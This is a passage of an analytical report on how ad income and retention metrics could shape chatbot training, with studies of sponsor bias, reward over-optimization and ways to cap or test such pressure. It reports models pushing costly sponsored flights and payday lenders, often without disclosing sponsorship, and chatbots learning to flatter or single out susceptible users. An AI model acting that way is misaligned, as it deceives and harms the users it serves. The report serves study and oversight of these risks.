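| Route | What Tansy's engineers would do | Do OpenAI's promises exclude it? | Public evidence about OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ad income as a reward | Reward an answer if the user clicks the ad below it | Yes | None that it happens |
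| Comparison of answer models by ad income | Launch the candidate whose users bring in the most ad income | Probably, but the wording leaves room for dispute | None either way |
| Rewards for use | Reward longer or more frequent conversations, which create more places for ads | Only in part | Advertisers want more ad space, and OpenAI denies using ads to prolong use |
| Instructions or retrieval that favor sponsors | Tell Tansy to prefer sponsors, or rank their pages first when it searches the web | Yes, for ordinary answers | None for ordinary answers |
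| Training of the ad-choosing model | Train the ad system on clicks and purchases and leave the answers alone | No | OpenAI says it uses such data to optimize campaigns |

A reward for ad income would favor answers that get users to click on ads. Suppose 1% of users click when Tansy fully answers a question about running shoes, and 1.5% click when it leaves the choice of shoe open. At $2.22 per click, the complete answer earns 2.2 cents on average and the vaguer one 3.3 cents. OpenAI can connect clicks with the conversations in which the ads appeared, so it has the data for such a reward. But it promises to optimize answers for what is "most helpful to you," and such a reward would plainly break that promise.

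Ad income can influence a chatbot more subtly when a company uses it to compare candidate models, because the model never receives a signal about advertising. If each Tansy user sees ten ads a week and clicks on 1% of them, ads earn about 22 cents per user per week. A one-week test with 50,000 users in each group would usually detect a 6% difference in ad income, though the difference would have to be somewhat larger if users vary a lot in how often they click. If two candidates did equally well on everything else, a manager could easily choose the one that earned 8% more. The company could still claim that no ad had influenced an answer, since no ad was present when the model wrote it. OpenAI's sentence about helpfulness seems to rule out choosing a model this way, but none of the five principles mentions launch decisions.

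Rewards for usage are the hardest to judge. According to an ad buyer in Digiday's *OpenAI moves to make ChatGPT ads more measurable*, ChatGPT handles about 2.5 billion prompts a day, compared with Google's 15 billion searches, and offers only one ad placement where Google has several. Advertisers complain that there isn't enough ad space for the money they want to spend. OpenAI could create more space through longer conversations, more users or more ads per answer. Marketing Brew reports that OpenAI is already testing several ads in some answers. Showing more ads per answer reduces the need for longer conversations, but it also raises what each further message can earn.

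Asad Awan, who leads product and engineering for OpenAI's ads, told AdExchanger that the company isn't using ads to keep people on ChatGPT longer. He was talking about the ads, not about how OpenAI trains the model that writes the answers. The January principle covers optimization, but only for time spent. OpenAI could follow it and still have a target for daily active users, such as the one in its October 2025 memo, because people can come back more often and stay for less time.

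So far, only the model that chooses ads clearly learns from advertising. The orchestrator is a language model that reads private conversations, and training it on clicks or purchases would carry some of the risks of training a chatbot on ratings. Williams and colleagues' chatbot learned to single out susceptible users, and an ad system trained on purchases could similarly learn that some people buy more when they are anxious, even if no engineer wanted it to.

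OpenAI's check on user value should guard against this, but how well it works depends on how the company measures that value. In February, OpenAI said it would use ad performance and feedback to improve relevance. If it estimates user value mainly from clicks and dismissals, the check and the sales target will favor much the same ads.

The line between ads and answers is less clear in Sponsored Agents, which OpenAI introduced on September 16 in *Reimagining advertising with AI*. A user who clicks an ad can talk to an agent sponsored by the business. AdExchanger's *OpenAI Says Sponsored Chats Are The Future* reports that the brand chooses the information the agent uses, such as a list of products or a help center. The promise about ChatGPT's answers doesn't cover this conversation, so the user has to remember whether ChatGPT or the sponsored agent is replying. OpenAI wants the two experiences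 to resemble each other. Its job posting *Software Engineer, Ad Formats* asks engineers to work with its research staff on ads that "feel native" to ChatGPT.

### What models do when a prompt favors a sponsor

Anyone with access to a model can test how it responds to instructions that favor a sponsor. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models from seven families, including GPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Each model played a flight-booking assistant whose system prompt asked it to prioritize airlines that paid the company a commission. The researchers worded this as a suggestion so that a model could decline. They chose the sponsors at random in each trial to cancel out any preference for a brand, and ran 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning setting and type of user.

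In the first experiment, the assistant had to recommend either a cheap flight or a sponsored one that cost almost twice as much. Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. The table gives the averages for five of the models, all of which now have successors.

| Model | Recommended the expensive sponsored flight |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% |
| Qwen 3 Next | 70% |
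| GPT-5.1 | 50% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 28% |

Models recommended the sponsored flight 64% of the time to users who seemed wealthy and 49% of the time to users who seemed poor. When models reasoned before answering, the rate rose by about 17 percentage points for wealthy users and fell by nine points for poorer users, though the fall was within the margin of error.

To find out whether the models were weighing the money involved, Wu and colleagues varied the commission from 1% to 20% and the user's wealth from $400 to $200,000. They then fitted the formula

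log-odds of recommending the sponsor = α + β · (c_n − c_s) / w + γ · r · c_s

where c_n and c_s are the prices of the ordinary and sponsored flights, w is the user's wealth and r is the commission rate. The term α captures how far the model leans toward the sponsor regardless of the money. A larger β means that it cares more about the extra cost to the user, and a larger γ that it cares more about the company's commission.

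Most models favored the sponsor and took account of the user's wealth, but they responded less consistently to the commission. They seem to have been following an instruction rather than optimizing for revenue. Training with a reward for ad income could change that, because the model would learn which recommendations earn more. Wu and colleagues caution that some models already chose the sponsor so often that a higher commission could make little difference.

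In another experiment, the user asked to book with a particular airline that was not a sponsor. GPT-5.1 brought up a sponsored alternative in 88% of cases, and Grok 4.1 always did. The researchers found no false statements about the flights. But when models mentioned a sponsored flight, they failed to disclose the sponsorship 65% of the time on average, which could breach US rules on deceptive advertising.

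The results were worse when the product was harmful. A user with serious money problems asked for advice, and the system prompt told the model to promote payday lenders, which charge very high rates for short loans, if this was necessary for the user's benefit. Claude 4.5 Opus almost never recommended them, but every other model tested did so at least 60% of the time.

A company can reduce the bias by telling the model to act only in the customer's interest. This worked for most models, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini usually recommended the sponsor more often, whatever their instructions. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated the experiments on twelve models and found that a thirty-token request from the user removed the sponsor's advantage in all of them. But this only helps users who suspect a bias, and it did not work for harmful products.

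Wu and colleagues introduced sponsorship only through prompts. They did not train a model to favor sponsors, and they left tests of reward models to later work. Their results are strong evidence that a sentence or two in a system prompt can tilt recommendations toward sponsors, but they do not show that OpenAI gives ChatGPT such instructions or that ad revenue affects its training.

### What users notice

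Users object mostly to advertising they can see. In *LLMAdBench*, Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) matched each of 258 conversations with an ad and placed the ad before the answer, early in it, late in it or after it, leaving the rest of the answer unchanged. People compared the versions in pairs, once with the ad labeled as sponsored and once without a label, and answered six questions about each pair, which gave 18,576 judgments.

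Participants in the experiment tended to prefer placements where the ad was harder to notice. When the ad was labeled, their preference shifted toward placing it at the end of the answer, where ChatGPT first put its ads. This suggests that people mind an ad inside the answer less if it isn't labeled. A company that chose its ad format only by asking which answer people prefer could end up with hidden ads. The participants judged other people's conversations, so the experiment doesn't show how they would react to ads in their own.

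*Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports an April 2025 survey of 48 people about ads in chatbot answers. Almost 65% called such ads unacceptable and 4% called them acceptable. A common worry was that people would not notice hidden ads because they trust the AI. The sample was small, and the survey took place before ChatGPT had ads. The paper also cites earlier work in which ads that a model had blended into its answers were difficult to recognize.

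Quality tests may not detect ads in a chatbot's answers. *Ads that Talk Back* (2024) found that instructing a model to serve ads lowered its scores on some benchmarks by only about 2%.

Xu and colleagues propose that the model should write its answer first and that a separate system should then insert ads written in advance. This would let the company screen every ad and label it clearly. OpenAI describes a similar separation. It is a good safeguard against ads that change the text of a particular answer, but it does not prevent a company from using ad income to decide which model writes the answers.

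### The dispute over ad-funded chatbots

Critics argue that advertising puts pressure on a company, that this pressure affects how it trains its chatbot, and that its promises to prevent this weaken over time. The evidence for these three claims varies widely in quality.

Few people dispute that advertising creates pressure. Sam Altman said in October 2024 that ads "fundamentally misalign a user's incentives" with the company's, and called them a last resort, according to Tubefilter's *OpenAI's CEO said ads were a "last resort" business model* (2026). AdExchanger reports that OpenAI wants $100 billion a year from ads by 2030. Its ad income had reached an annual rate of $3 billion by late November 2026, and would have to multiply by about 2.4 every year for four years to meet that goal.

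OpenAI argues that ads fund access for people who can't or won't subscribe. When Anthropic ran Super Bowl commercials in February that criticized ads in chatbots, Altman replied that more Texans use ChatGPT for free than people in the whole country use Claude, according to *OpenAI COO says ads will be 'an iterative process'*. The access argument is serious, and Ji and colleagues' model of advertising and subscriptions partly supports it.

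Anthropic had promised that month to keep Claude free of ads. It argued that even ads outside the answers would give a company a reason to maximize engagement, but it did not rule out changing its policy. The pledge is easy to check, at least for visible ads. It costs Anthropic less than it would cost OpenAI, which has far more free users to pay for. The pledge doesn't stop Anthropic from training for engagement to sell subscriptions.

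Google and Meta make most of their money from advertising. Google sells ads in the AI features of its search engine, but Demis Hassabis, who runs its AI laboratory, said in January 2026 that Google had no plans for ads in its Gemini chatbot. Meta announced in 2025 that it would use people's conversations with Meta AI to choose the ads and posts they see in its apps, so it can profit from a chat without showing an ad beside the answer.

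No public evidence shows that OpenAI has used ad income to reward answers or choose between models. That is not very reassuring, since such decisions would be visible only inside the company. *OpenAI's New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, points out that users can't audit the training data or the fine-tuning for a slight tilt toward a product. The critics' best evidence is the GPT-4o update of April 2025, which shows that a business metric can influence a launch, but ChatGPT had no ads at the time.

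OpenAI also argues that trust is its most important asset, so it would be foolish to let advertisers buy answers. Samantha Jacobson, its vice president of monetization partnerships, said that it would protect trust even at the expense of revenue, according to Digiday's *OpenAI would like to remind marketers*. In March, OpenAI reported that ads had not affected its measures of consumer trust. Protecting trust is a good reason to avoid intrusive or misleading ads, which users notice. It is a much weaker reason to avoid a small bias in the answers, because people who don't detect the bias will go on trusting the chatbot.

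Zoë Hitzig, an economist and researcher at OpenAI, resigned when the ad test began and explained her reasons in a New York Times essay, which Workshop Digital's *What You Need To Know About ChatGPT Ads* mentions. She did not object to advertising itself, and she thought the first ads would probably follow OpenAI's principles. But she thought the money would give the company strong reasons to override its rules later, and she compared this with Facebook's broken promises on privacy.

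Facebook is a good precedent for her argument. According to Digiday, the company settled with the Federal Trade Commission over its privacy promises in 2011, an outside firm later obtained data on up to 87 million people, and a $5 billion penalty followed in 2019.

OpenAI's own rules have loosened in several places since February:

- The company said then that ads could not appear near topics such as mental health. Its engineers now say that an ad may be acceptable when someone is learning about mental illness, though not when discussing their own.
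- It has opened advertising to more regulated industries.
- It promised guardrails against narrow targeting, but it now lets advertisers target lists of particular people by email address or phone number.

OpenAI had described the February topic restrictions as rules for a test and said it would expand "responsibly," so it broke no promise with the first two changes. Targeting by email address is harder to reconcile with the promised guardrails. The wording of the central promise, that ads do not influence answers, did not change from January to August.

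### Is a chatbot more like search or social media?

People who think ads and answers can coexist usually point to search engines. Google has sold labeled ads next to unpaid results for more than two decades, using separate systems for the two. The comparison fits ChatGPT's current ads, which are matched to what the user is trying to do.

A search engine shows several results side by side, so users can compare them. A chatbot usually gives one answer, and users may not notice if it leaves out a sponsor's competitor. The chatbot can also argue for a product. Schneier on Security's *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* (2026) cites a review of 121 randomized trials, which found that AI models were as good as people at changing attitudes and behavior.

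Search engines have also had problems with their results that did not come from selling rankings. CIPPIC cites a long-term study in which search engines struggled to keep product reviews written to rank well from crowding out better ones. A chatbot that reads the web before it answers can pick up the same material even if its company's advertising department has no influence on the answers.

Social media is the better comparison for how companies train chatbots. Like feeds, chatbots learn from users' reactions, and they often know more about a person's worries than feeds do. The comparison fits less well where a chatbot earns its ad income mainly from shopping questions, because an extra hour of conversation then adds little ad income. It would fit better if OpenAI earned money from ads in conversations unrelated to shopping. This has already begun on a small scale. Gopalratnam told AdExchanger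 that someone who asks for help formatting a résumé may see an ad for a graphic design service.

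## When a business metric becomes an open-ended objective

Tansy's managers could aim to keep 30-day retention above 39% or to raise it with every release. The first goal stops affecting the model once retention is high enough, but the second affects it for as long as the company releases models. Optimization with no stopping point is called open-ended optimization.

### Good enough or as high as possible

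In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), the economist Herbert Simon described a house seller who considers $15,000 an acceptable price and takes the first offer above it. Simon used the psychologists' term "aspiration level" for the acceptable price, and economists call this way of choosing satisficing. The seller only needs to know whether an offer is good enough, whereas to maximize she would also need to know how likely every later offer is.

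Simon anticipated the objection that anyone would rather have $25,000 than $16,000. He replied that the seller may have to decide on each offer before she sees the next, and that extra money may matter less to her above a certain amount. The first argument doesn't apply to Tansy's managers, because they see all their candidates' test results together. The second applies better to their users than to the company. A point of retention earns the company about as much at 45% as at 40%, but a user who already comes back whenever she needs help gains little from coming back more often.

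In *Satisficing*, Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022) reviewed more than 60 years of research and found that satisficing is usually worse than optimizing when people know the odds, but can work very well when they don't. A chatbot company is in both positions, because it can estimate how much a point of retention earns but knows little about how that point affects its users.

### Four uses of the same number

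Let m be Tansy's 30-day retention, t a fixed level, and m_last the retention of the version now in use. The company can use m in four ways.

| Use | Formula | Where the pressure ends |
|---|---|---|
| Plain reward | reward = m | Nowhere |
| Capped reward | reward = min(m, t) | At t, where the reward stops growing |
| Fixed floor | launch if m ≥ t | At t |
| Rising baseline | launch if m ≥ m_last | Nowhere, because every launch resets m_last |

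Suppose that for each release the engineers can build three versions from the current one. The teaser version ends its answers with a hook to bring the user back tomorrow and raises retention by 1 point. The steady version raises it by 0.2 points. The brief version finishes the user's task sooner and lowers retention by 0.4 points. The brief version is the most helpful and the teaser version the least. The company picks the version with the highest reward. If several versions tie or pass the launch rule, it picks the most helpful of those. The retention cap is 41% and the floor is 39%.

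| Release | Plain reward | Capped reward | Fixed floor | Rising baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 40.0% | 40.0% | 40.0% | 40.0% |
| 1 | 41.0% | 41.0% | 39.6% | 40.2% |
| 2 | 42.0% | 41.2% | 39.2% | 40.4% |
| 3 | 43.0% | 41.4% | 39.4% | 40.6% |
| 4 | 44.0% | 41.0% | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| 5 | 45.0% | 41.2% | 39.2% | 41.0% |
| Times the brief version launched | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 |

The rising baseline will take retention to 45% after 25 releases, a level the plain reward reached in five. It looks harmless after five releases because retention has gone up by only one point, and no launch has raised it by more than 0.2 points. Under the capped reward and the fixed floor, retention fluctuates near the level each one sets. The brief version, which is the best for users, can never launch under the rising baseline, even though the rule seems to require only that retention doesn't fall.

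Measurement error makes the rule stricter than it looks. With 50,000 users per version, the measured difference between two versions has a standard error of about 0.31 points. The steady version would therefore fail about a quarter of its tests even though it is slightly better than its predecessor, while the teaser version would almost never fail. This gives a team that doesn't want to lose two months of work a reason to add the teaser.

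A fixed floor can also turn into a rising baseline if managers keep raising it. Simon expected aspiration levels to rise when people easily find satisfactory options and to fall when they don't, and he thought the two adjustments might well be unequal. A company that raises its floor after every good year and never lowers it after a bad one has a rising baseline with a delay. Growth targets can work the same way. OpenAI's goal in October 2025 was to increase daily active users by 5% from the current level, so renewing it every year would mean aiming higher every year.

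### When a proxy goes too far

A steady rise in retention does not always mean that users are better off. Lambert describes over-optimization as the case in which a model really does improve on the proxy, but the proxy no longer tracks what users want.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this using a reward model with 6 billion weights in place of human judges. They used its choices to train smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion weights, and then trained a language model to score well on the smaller ones. Because the large model could score any answer, they could track both the quality predicted by the small models and the "true" quality according to the large one. Predicted quality kept rising, while true quality rose to a peak and then fell.

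Let d be the square root of the KL divergence, the measure of how far a model has drifted from its starting point. In reinforcement learning, the true gain followed the formula

R(d) = d · (α − β · log d)

and when the researchers instead picked the best of n answers, it followed d · (α − βd). Here α sets how quickly quality improves at first, and β how quickly the reward model's errors catch up. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.4, the reinforcement learning formula gives:

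| Drift d | 1 | 2 | 4.5 | 8 | 10 | 12.2 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True gain | 1.00 | 1.45 | 1.79 | 1.35 | 0.79 | 0 | −1.25 |

The gain peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and falls to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula from data with n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in its training data, the reward model will keep scoring longer answers higher even past the length where they stop being better.

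*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) found the same rise and fall in a similar setup. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) showed that Gao's formula also fits methods that learn from paired answers without a separate reward model. Correcting those methods for answer length did not remove the problem and may have made it worse.

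The safe distance depends on how much feedback a company has. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived an upper limit on the true gain in a simplified model:

gain ≤ σ · √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

M is the number of paired comparisons, K the permitted drift, σ the spread of quality among answers, and p the share of rated answers that are relevant to a given prompt. In the experiments, a judge with 70 billion weights labeled between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best achievable gain grew roughly with the square root of log M, though log M itself often fitted almost as well. Under either form, the gain rises slowly as comparisons are added. If every rated answer were relevant to every prompt, 500 times as many comparisons would raise the limit by only 37%, so Tansy can't justify much more drift by collecting more ratings.

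These experiments treat the large model's choices as the truth. Gao and colleagues point out that people's choices may also differ from what they really want, and that their setup doesn't measure this second gap. The second gap matters more for Tansy, since users can come back without being better off.

### Brakes on one run and on many

A business metric is unlikely to be a chatbot's only training objective. The drift penalty and other rewards, such as helpfulness, limit how far a single training run can push the model toward it. In Gao's experiments, the penalty worked like stopping training early. It determined how far the model moved from its starting point but didn't change the quality at any given distance, though the researchers caution that this may depend on their settings.

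The limit applies to the distance from where the run started, and most companies start the next run somewhere else. Suppose that moving Tansy x units toward more teasing answers earns x points of reward, and that the penalty is half the square of the distance from the starting version:

total = x − ½ · (x − x_start)²

The total is highest one unit from the start, so each run stops there. If every release starts from the previous one, Tansy is five units from the original model after five releases, and its penalties add up to 2.5 points. A single run that moved five units would gain 5 points and lose 12.5, so training would never go that far. Because KL divergence grows with the square of the distance, five runs that each reach a divergence of K from their starting model can produce a model with a divergence of 25K from the original.

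A competing reward fails in the same way if it is relative, like a flattery guardrail that compares each version only with the last. A helpfulness reward on a fixed scale works much better. If its weight also stays the same, Tansy will settle where the reward gained from more retention equals the reward lost from less helpfulness, however many releases follow. This is the strongest point in the objection, and it depends on the helpfulness score detecting the harm and on managers leaving the weights alone when growth slows.

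Repeated training can also improve a model, provided each round brings new feedback. Gao and colleagues estimated that splitting the same total drift into k rounds, with a new reward model each time, adds βd · log k to the true gain. With the invented values above, a total drift of d = 10 yields a true gain of 0.79 with a single reward model and 7.2 with five rounds and new reward models. The estimate assumes that α and β stay the same from round to round and that the new feedback measures what the company wants. New retention data would correct Tansy's mistakes about who comes back, but every new batch would still measure whether users come back, not whether they are better off.

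Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested repeated rounds of RLHF with a small language model and a simulated judge. Over-optimization shrank as feedback accumulated, but improvement leveled off after three rounds, and some over-optimization remained after four. When each round continued from the previous round's model, the drift accumulated, and a model that had gone too far did not recover. Its average true score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. Restarting from the original model each round was the most robust choice, but it limited how much the model could gain.

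Earlier models can still influence a new one when training restarts from the original weights. Meta's character models picked up emojis because their training data included conversations with earlier versions. The launch test may also still compare the new model with the last one, in which case the baseline keeps rising.

### Which conditions are necessary

Five conditions make open-ended pressure more likely or more harmful. The table tests whether the pressure could exist without each one.

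| Condition | Possible without it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| No fixed level at which the reward or rule is satisfied | No | A cap or floor that stays put ends the pressure once the model reaches it |
| A horizon that covers what users do later | Yes | A heart arrives at once, and a reward for hearts need not have an upper level |
| Repetition over releases | Yes | One long run without a brake went past the peak in Gao's experiments |
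| Power to change users | Yes, but gains dry up | With fixed tastes, the model eventually gets close to what users like best |
| No veto by a measure of benefit | Yes | The pressure continues and favors whatever passes the veto |

The only strict requirement for an open-ended objective is that it has no level beyond which further increases earn no more reward. A cap provides such a level only if it can be reached. Capping Tansy's retention reward at 95% would have no effect in practice, and neither does the natural maximum of 100%, which Tansy could reach only if no user ever stopped using it.

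The other conditions affect how far the pressure moves a model and what harm it does. When every training run limits how much the model can change, a metric needs many releases to move it far. A longer horizon can make users' dependence profitable, as in the example of the possessive answers. If the model can change users' tastes, the process has no natural end point, because those tastes can keep shifting.

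Meta's work on its character models met most of these conditions, since the team aimed for higher engagement, tested each public release against the last and reported no measure of users' well-being. The team's limit on win rates guards against errors in predicting engagement, but it does not help if engagement is the wrong target.

### Company, training process and model

A company can maximize a metric without any model pursuing it. Suppose Tansy's managers launch the candidate model with the highest retention, and users return to it more often because it writes more clearly. The company selected for retention and the training process selected for helpfulness, but the model doesn't need to represent whether users come back.

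A training reward affects the model more directly, but it may still teach only habits. Han and colleagues' chatbot learned a farewell that scored well in training, then used it on someone who had just said hello. A model that was aiming for hearts would be unlikely to do that.

One way to tell a habit from a goal is to change the facts the model is given. An engineer could tell Tansy in one conversation that the user comes back after complete answers, and in another that she comes back when an answer breaks off. A model with a habit of breaking off would do so in both conversations, while a model pursuing retention would do so only in the second. Wu and colleagues ran a similar test by varying the commission on sponsored flights, and most models did not respond consistently.

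*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies agents that maximize a fixed score for outcomes. It proves that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent tends to cause a catastrophe, because making the score safe would take an impractically large amount of information about what people want. Retention is a score for an outcome, but the result has limited implications for chatbots. The agent in the paper knows its environment thoroughly and picks the best possible plan for raising its score, and there is no good evidence that chatbots treat retention this way.

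Marklund and colleagues also found that limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount produces valuable results, which resembles the peak in Gao's curve. But in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, a model with 6 billion weights over-optimized no more than one with 1.2 billion. Two sizes are too few to show a trend, and Gao and colleagues warn that their results may not hold for models that can deliberately manipulate the score.

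The three cases need different corrections. Managers can change a launch rule and engineers can change a reward, but a goal that a model had already learned could remain after both changes.

### Remedies and their costs

The running plan from the start of this report shows how a cap works. Tansy's retention reward made the incomplete plan win by 0.785 to 0.780. If the retention score counts only up to 0.6, the incomplete plan's total drops to 0.765 and the complete plan wins. Any cap below 0.75 has this effect. Answers that bring users back still get credit, but a very high retention score can no longer make up for a worse answer.

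Engineers can also make a reward level off gradually. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) replaces the raw score with the predicted chance that a judge would prefer the answer to a reference answer. An answer that scores the same as the reference earns 0.50, one that scores two points higher earns 0.88, and one that scores four points higher earns 0.98, which leaves little more to gain. But if Tansy takes its reference answers from the latest release, every new release starts at 0.50 again.

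Choosing the level of a cap is difficult. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes a method that first trains models without a constraint, finds the score at which true quality starts to fall, and takes the most cautious estimate from several runs. It then trains the final model to reach that score while staying as close as possible to its starting point. The method needs a trusted measure of true quality, which researchers have in a simulation, but Tansy has no such measure of whether its users are better off.

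A fixed floor is simpler, since managers can usually say what level of retention the business needs. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) studies the equivalent in training, with one main objective and a minimum level for each of the others. The usual method raises the weight on a constraint while the model falls short of the minimum, and lowers it toward zero once the model is comfortably above it. Tansy could maximize helpfulness this way and give retention no weight above 39%, but the company would give up some growth. In the example with five releases, retention ended at 39.2% with the floor and 45% with the plain reward. Out of a million new users, 58,000 fewer would still be active after a month with the floor.

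Simon also considered choices involving several goals with no common measure. Under his rule, an option must meet a separate minimum for each goal, so a job's high salary can't make up for an unbearable climate. A launch veto works the same way, but it can cause false alarms. If a company runs ten independent checks and each wrongly fails 5% of acceptable candidates, about 40% of acceptable candidates will fail at least one. Managers under pressure to ship will then be tempted to overrule the checks, even when one has found a real problem.

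Quantilization limits how hard a system searches for a high score. The system picks at random from the top-scoring fraction q of the answers an ordinary model would give, instead of always choosing the highest-scoring one. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) gives the exact definition. Ignoring ties at the cutoff score, an answer x in that fraction has probability P(x)/q, where P(x) is the ordinary model's probability of giving x, and every other answer has probability zero. No answer therefore becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before. If the ordinary model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 times, a quantilizer with q = 10% gives one at most once in 1,000, even if the harmful answers all score highest.

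Quantilizing gives lower scores than choosing the best answer. If scores follow a bell curve, the average answer in the top 10% is 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 3.24 for the best of a thousand. *Embedded Agency* also raises the question of where a trusted set of ordinary answers would come from. Past releases are a poor source. If Tansy trains each release to imitate its quantilized answers and uses that release as the next ordinary model, the limit on harmful answers grows from 0.1% to 1% and then to 10%, and after the fourth release there is no limit. These are worst cases, but the safeguard still depends on the quality of the fixed model.

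Someone also has to choose the fraction q. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) takes the threshold for its quantilizing agent as given and leaves open the question of when an agent could set its own.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) questions whether limiting optimization is worthwhile, because it makes an agent worse at planning and carrying out every task. This is a serious objection to weakening a whole system, but a weaker objection to limiting a single business metric. Tansy could train as hard as it likes on arithmetic, where a program can check the answer, and cap only the reward for bringing users back.

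## Commitments not to optimize for engagement, and how to test them

If Tansy's managers capped the retention reward or set a fixed floor, the evidence would be in the company's files, and users would see only its public promises. OpenAI has made several promises about engagement since it withdrew the GPT-4o update in April 2025, but most of them contain less information about training than they seem to.

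### What the promises cover

OpenAI wrote in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) that it cared less about time spent or clicks than about whether users left having done what they came for, and that less time in the product is often a sign that ChatGPT worked. It also said that it tracked whether people came back daily, weekly or monthly, and that it expected people who found ChatGPT helpful to subscribe long term.

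The post therefore rejects one engagement metric and endorses another. HH, the flattering GPT-4o candidate, would have counted as a success by the endorsed metric. The October 2025 internal goal for daily active users is also compatible with the post. OpenAI said it was getting better at measuring long-term usefulness, but did not explain how.

In September 2025 OpenAI added a section called "No other objectives" to its Model Spec. The October version (OpenAI, *Model Spec*, 2025) forbids the model to pursue "revenue or upsell for OpenAI" as a goal. The rule has the highest level of authority, so no user, developer or system message can override it. In OpenAI's example, a free-plan user who is short of money and mostly wants quick coding hints asks about upgrading. The model should compare the plans and say that the free one may be enough. It may recommend a paid plan only if that clearly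 fits the user's needs.

This rule covers the model's goals, not the company's. If Tansy cut its running plans short only out of habit, and not to raise revenue, it might not be breaking the rule.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) describes the section more broadly, as a commitment about OpenAI's own intention to optimize answers for the user's benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site." The October version of the section doesn't mention time, though OpenAI revised the Spec in December and may have changed the wording. The March statement is the strongest of these promises because it concerns training. But someone has to decide which time is beneficial, and that is hard in a case like the lonely user's.

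Under Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, the model should not foster engagement or reliance that isn't in the person's interest. Like the Model Spec, the constitution mainly describes how the model should behave. Meta's character team, by contrast, openly set out to raise engagement.

| Promise | Training rewards | Choice between candidates | Launch rules |
|---|---|---|---|
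| OpenAI, May 2025: behavior problems can block a launch | No | No | Yes, without thresholds |
| OpenAI, August 2025: success is not time spent | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Model Spec, October 2025: no revenue goal | Only the goals the model ends up with | No | No |
| OpenAI, January 2026: no optimizing for time spent, as part of its ad principles | Yes, for time | Unclear | Unclear |
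| OpenAI, March 2026: user benefit, not revenue or non-beneficial time | Yes, as an intention | Probably, as an intention | Not mentioned |
| Anthropic, January 2026: no unhealthy engagement or reliance | Only the resulting behavior | No | No |

None of these promises clearly rules out choosing the candidate that brings people back most often.

### Testing a rule about behavior

Rules about behavior are the easiest to check, and OpenAI has released its own test. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) uses 596 short conversations that cover 225 clauses of the Spec. OpenAI's own GPT-5 Thinking graded each answer five times on a scale from 1 to 7, and a median of 6 or 7 counted as compliant. GPT-4o complied in 72% of cases, GPT-5 Thinking in 89% and GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87%.

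The gap between GPT-4o and the later models is far too large to be due to chance, although part of it may exist because OpenAI trained GPT-4o on an older Spec. The two-point difference between the later models is within the margin of error, which is nearly four points. Guo and Wolfe also warn that the prompts are simple and everyday, and that the totals don't weight clauses by importance.

The suite has fewer than three prompts per clause on average. A model that passes all three prompts about upselling could still fail as many as 63% of such prompts, because a model with that failure rate would pass three in a row 5% of the time. An outsider could write 300 variations on the free-plan question, with different users and different reasons to upgrade. If the model passed every one, the upper limit on its failure rate would drop to 1%.

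### How many answers a flattery test needs

Gradual change is harder to detect. Tansy's share of flattering answers, for example, crept up over twelve releases chosen by retention. To look for this, a tester could put each question to Tansy from two opposite points of view and count how often it agrees with both. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from p₁ to p₂ at the 5% significance level, the tester needs about

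n = 7.85 · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

different questions for each version. If this count matches the share of flattering answers, the numbers are:

| Versions compared | Flattery rate | Questions per version |
|---|---|---|
| Start and release 1 | 10.0% and 10.5% | 58,000 |
| Start and release 6 | 10.0% and 13.0% | 1,800 |
| Start and release 12 | 10.0% and 15.9% | 500 |

A tester needs only a few hundred questions to detect a change by comparing each release with the same old version, but would need an enormous test if they compared it with the previous release. The table assumes perfect grading. If the grader misses 20% of the flattering cases and wrongly flags 5% of the others, the measured gap after twelve releases falls from 5.9 to 4.4 points, and the tester needs about 1,000 questions instead of 500.

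Testers also need access to the old version. OpenAI removed GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT in March 2026, according to its *Model Release Notes*, so testers should save answers while a version is still available. Developers can use some versions for longer, but these may behave differently than in ChatGPT. In January 2026, for example, OpenAI made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational in ChatGPT by changing its system prompt.

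Tests on fresh accounts will miss a chatbot that flatters only certain people, just as standard tests missed the targeting in Williams and colleagues' experiment. Testers should repeat the questions on accounts whose stored memories describe personal circumstances such as a recent divorce or a gambling habit.

### Accounts with and without ads

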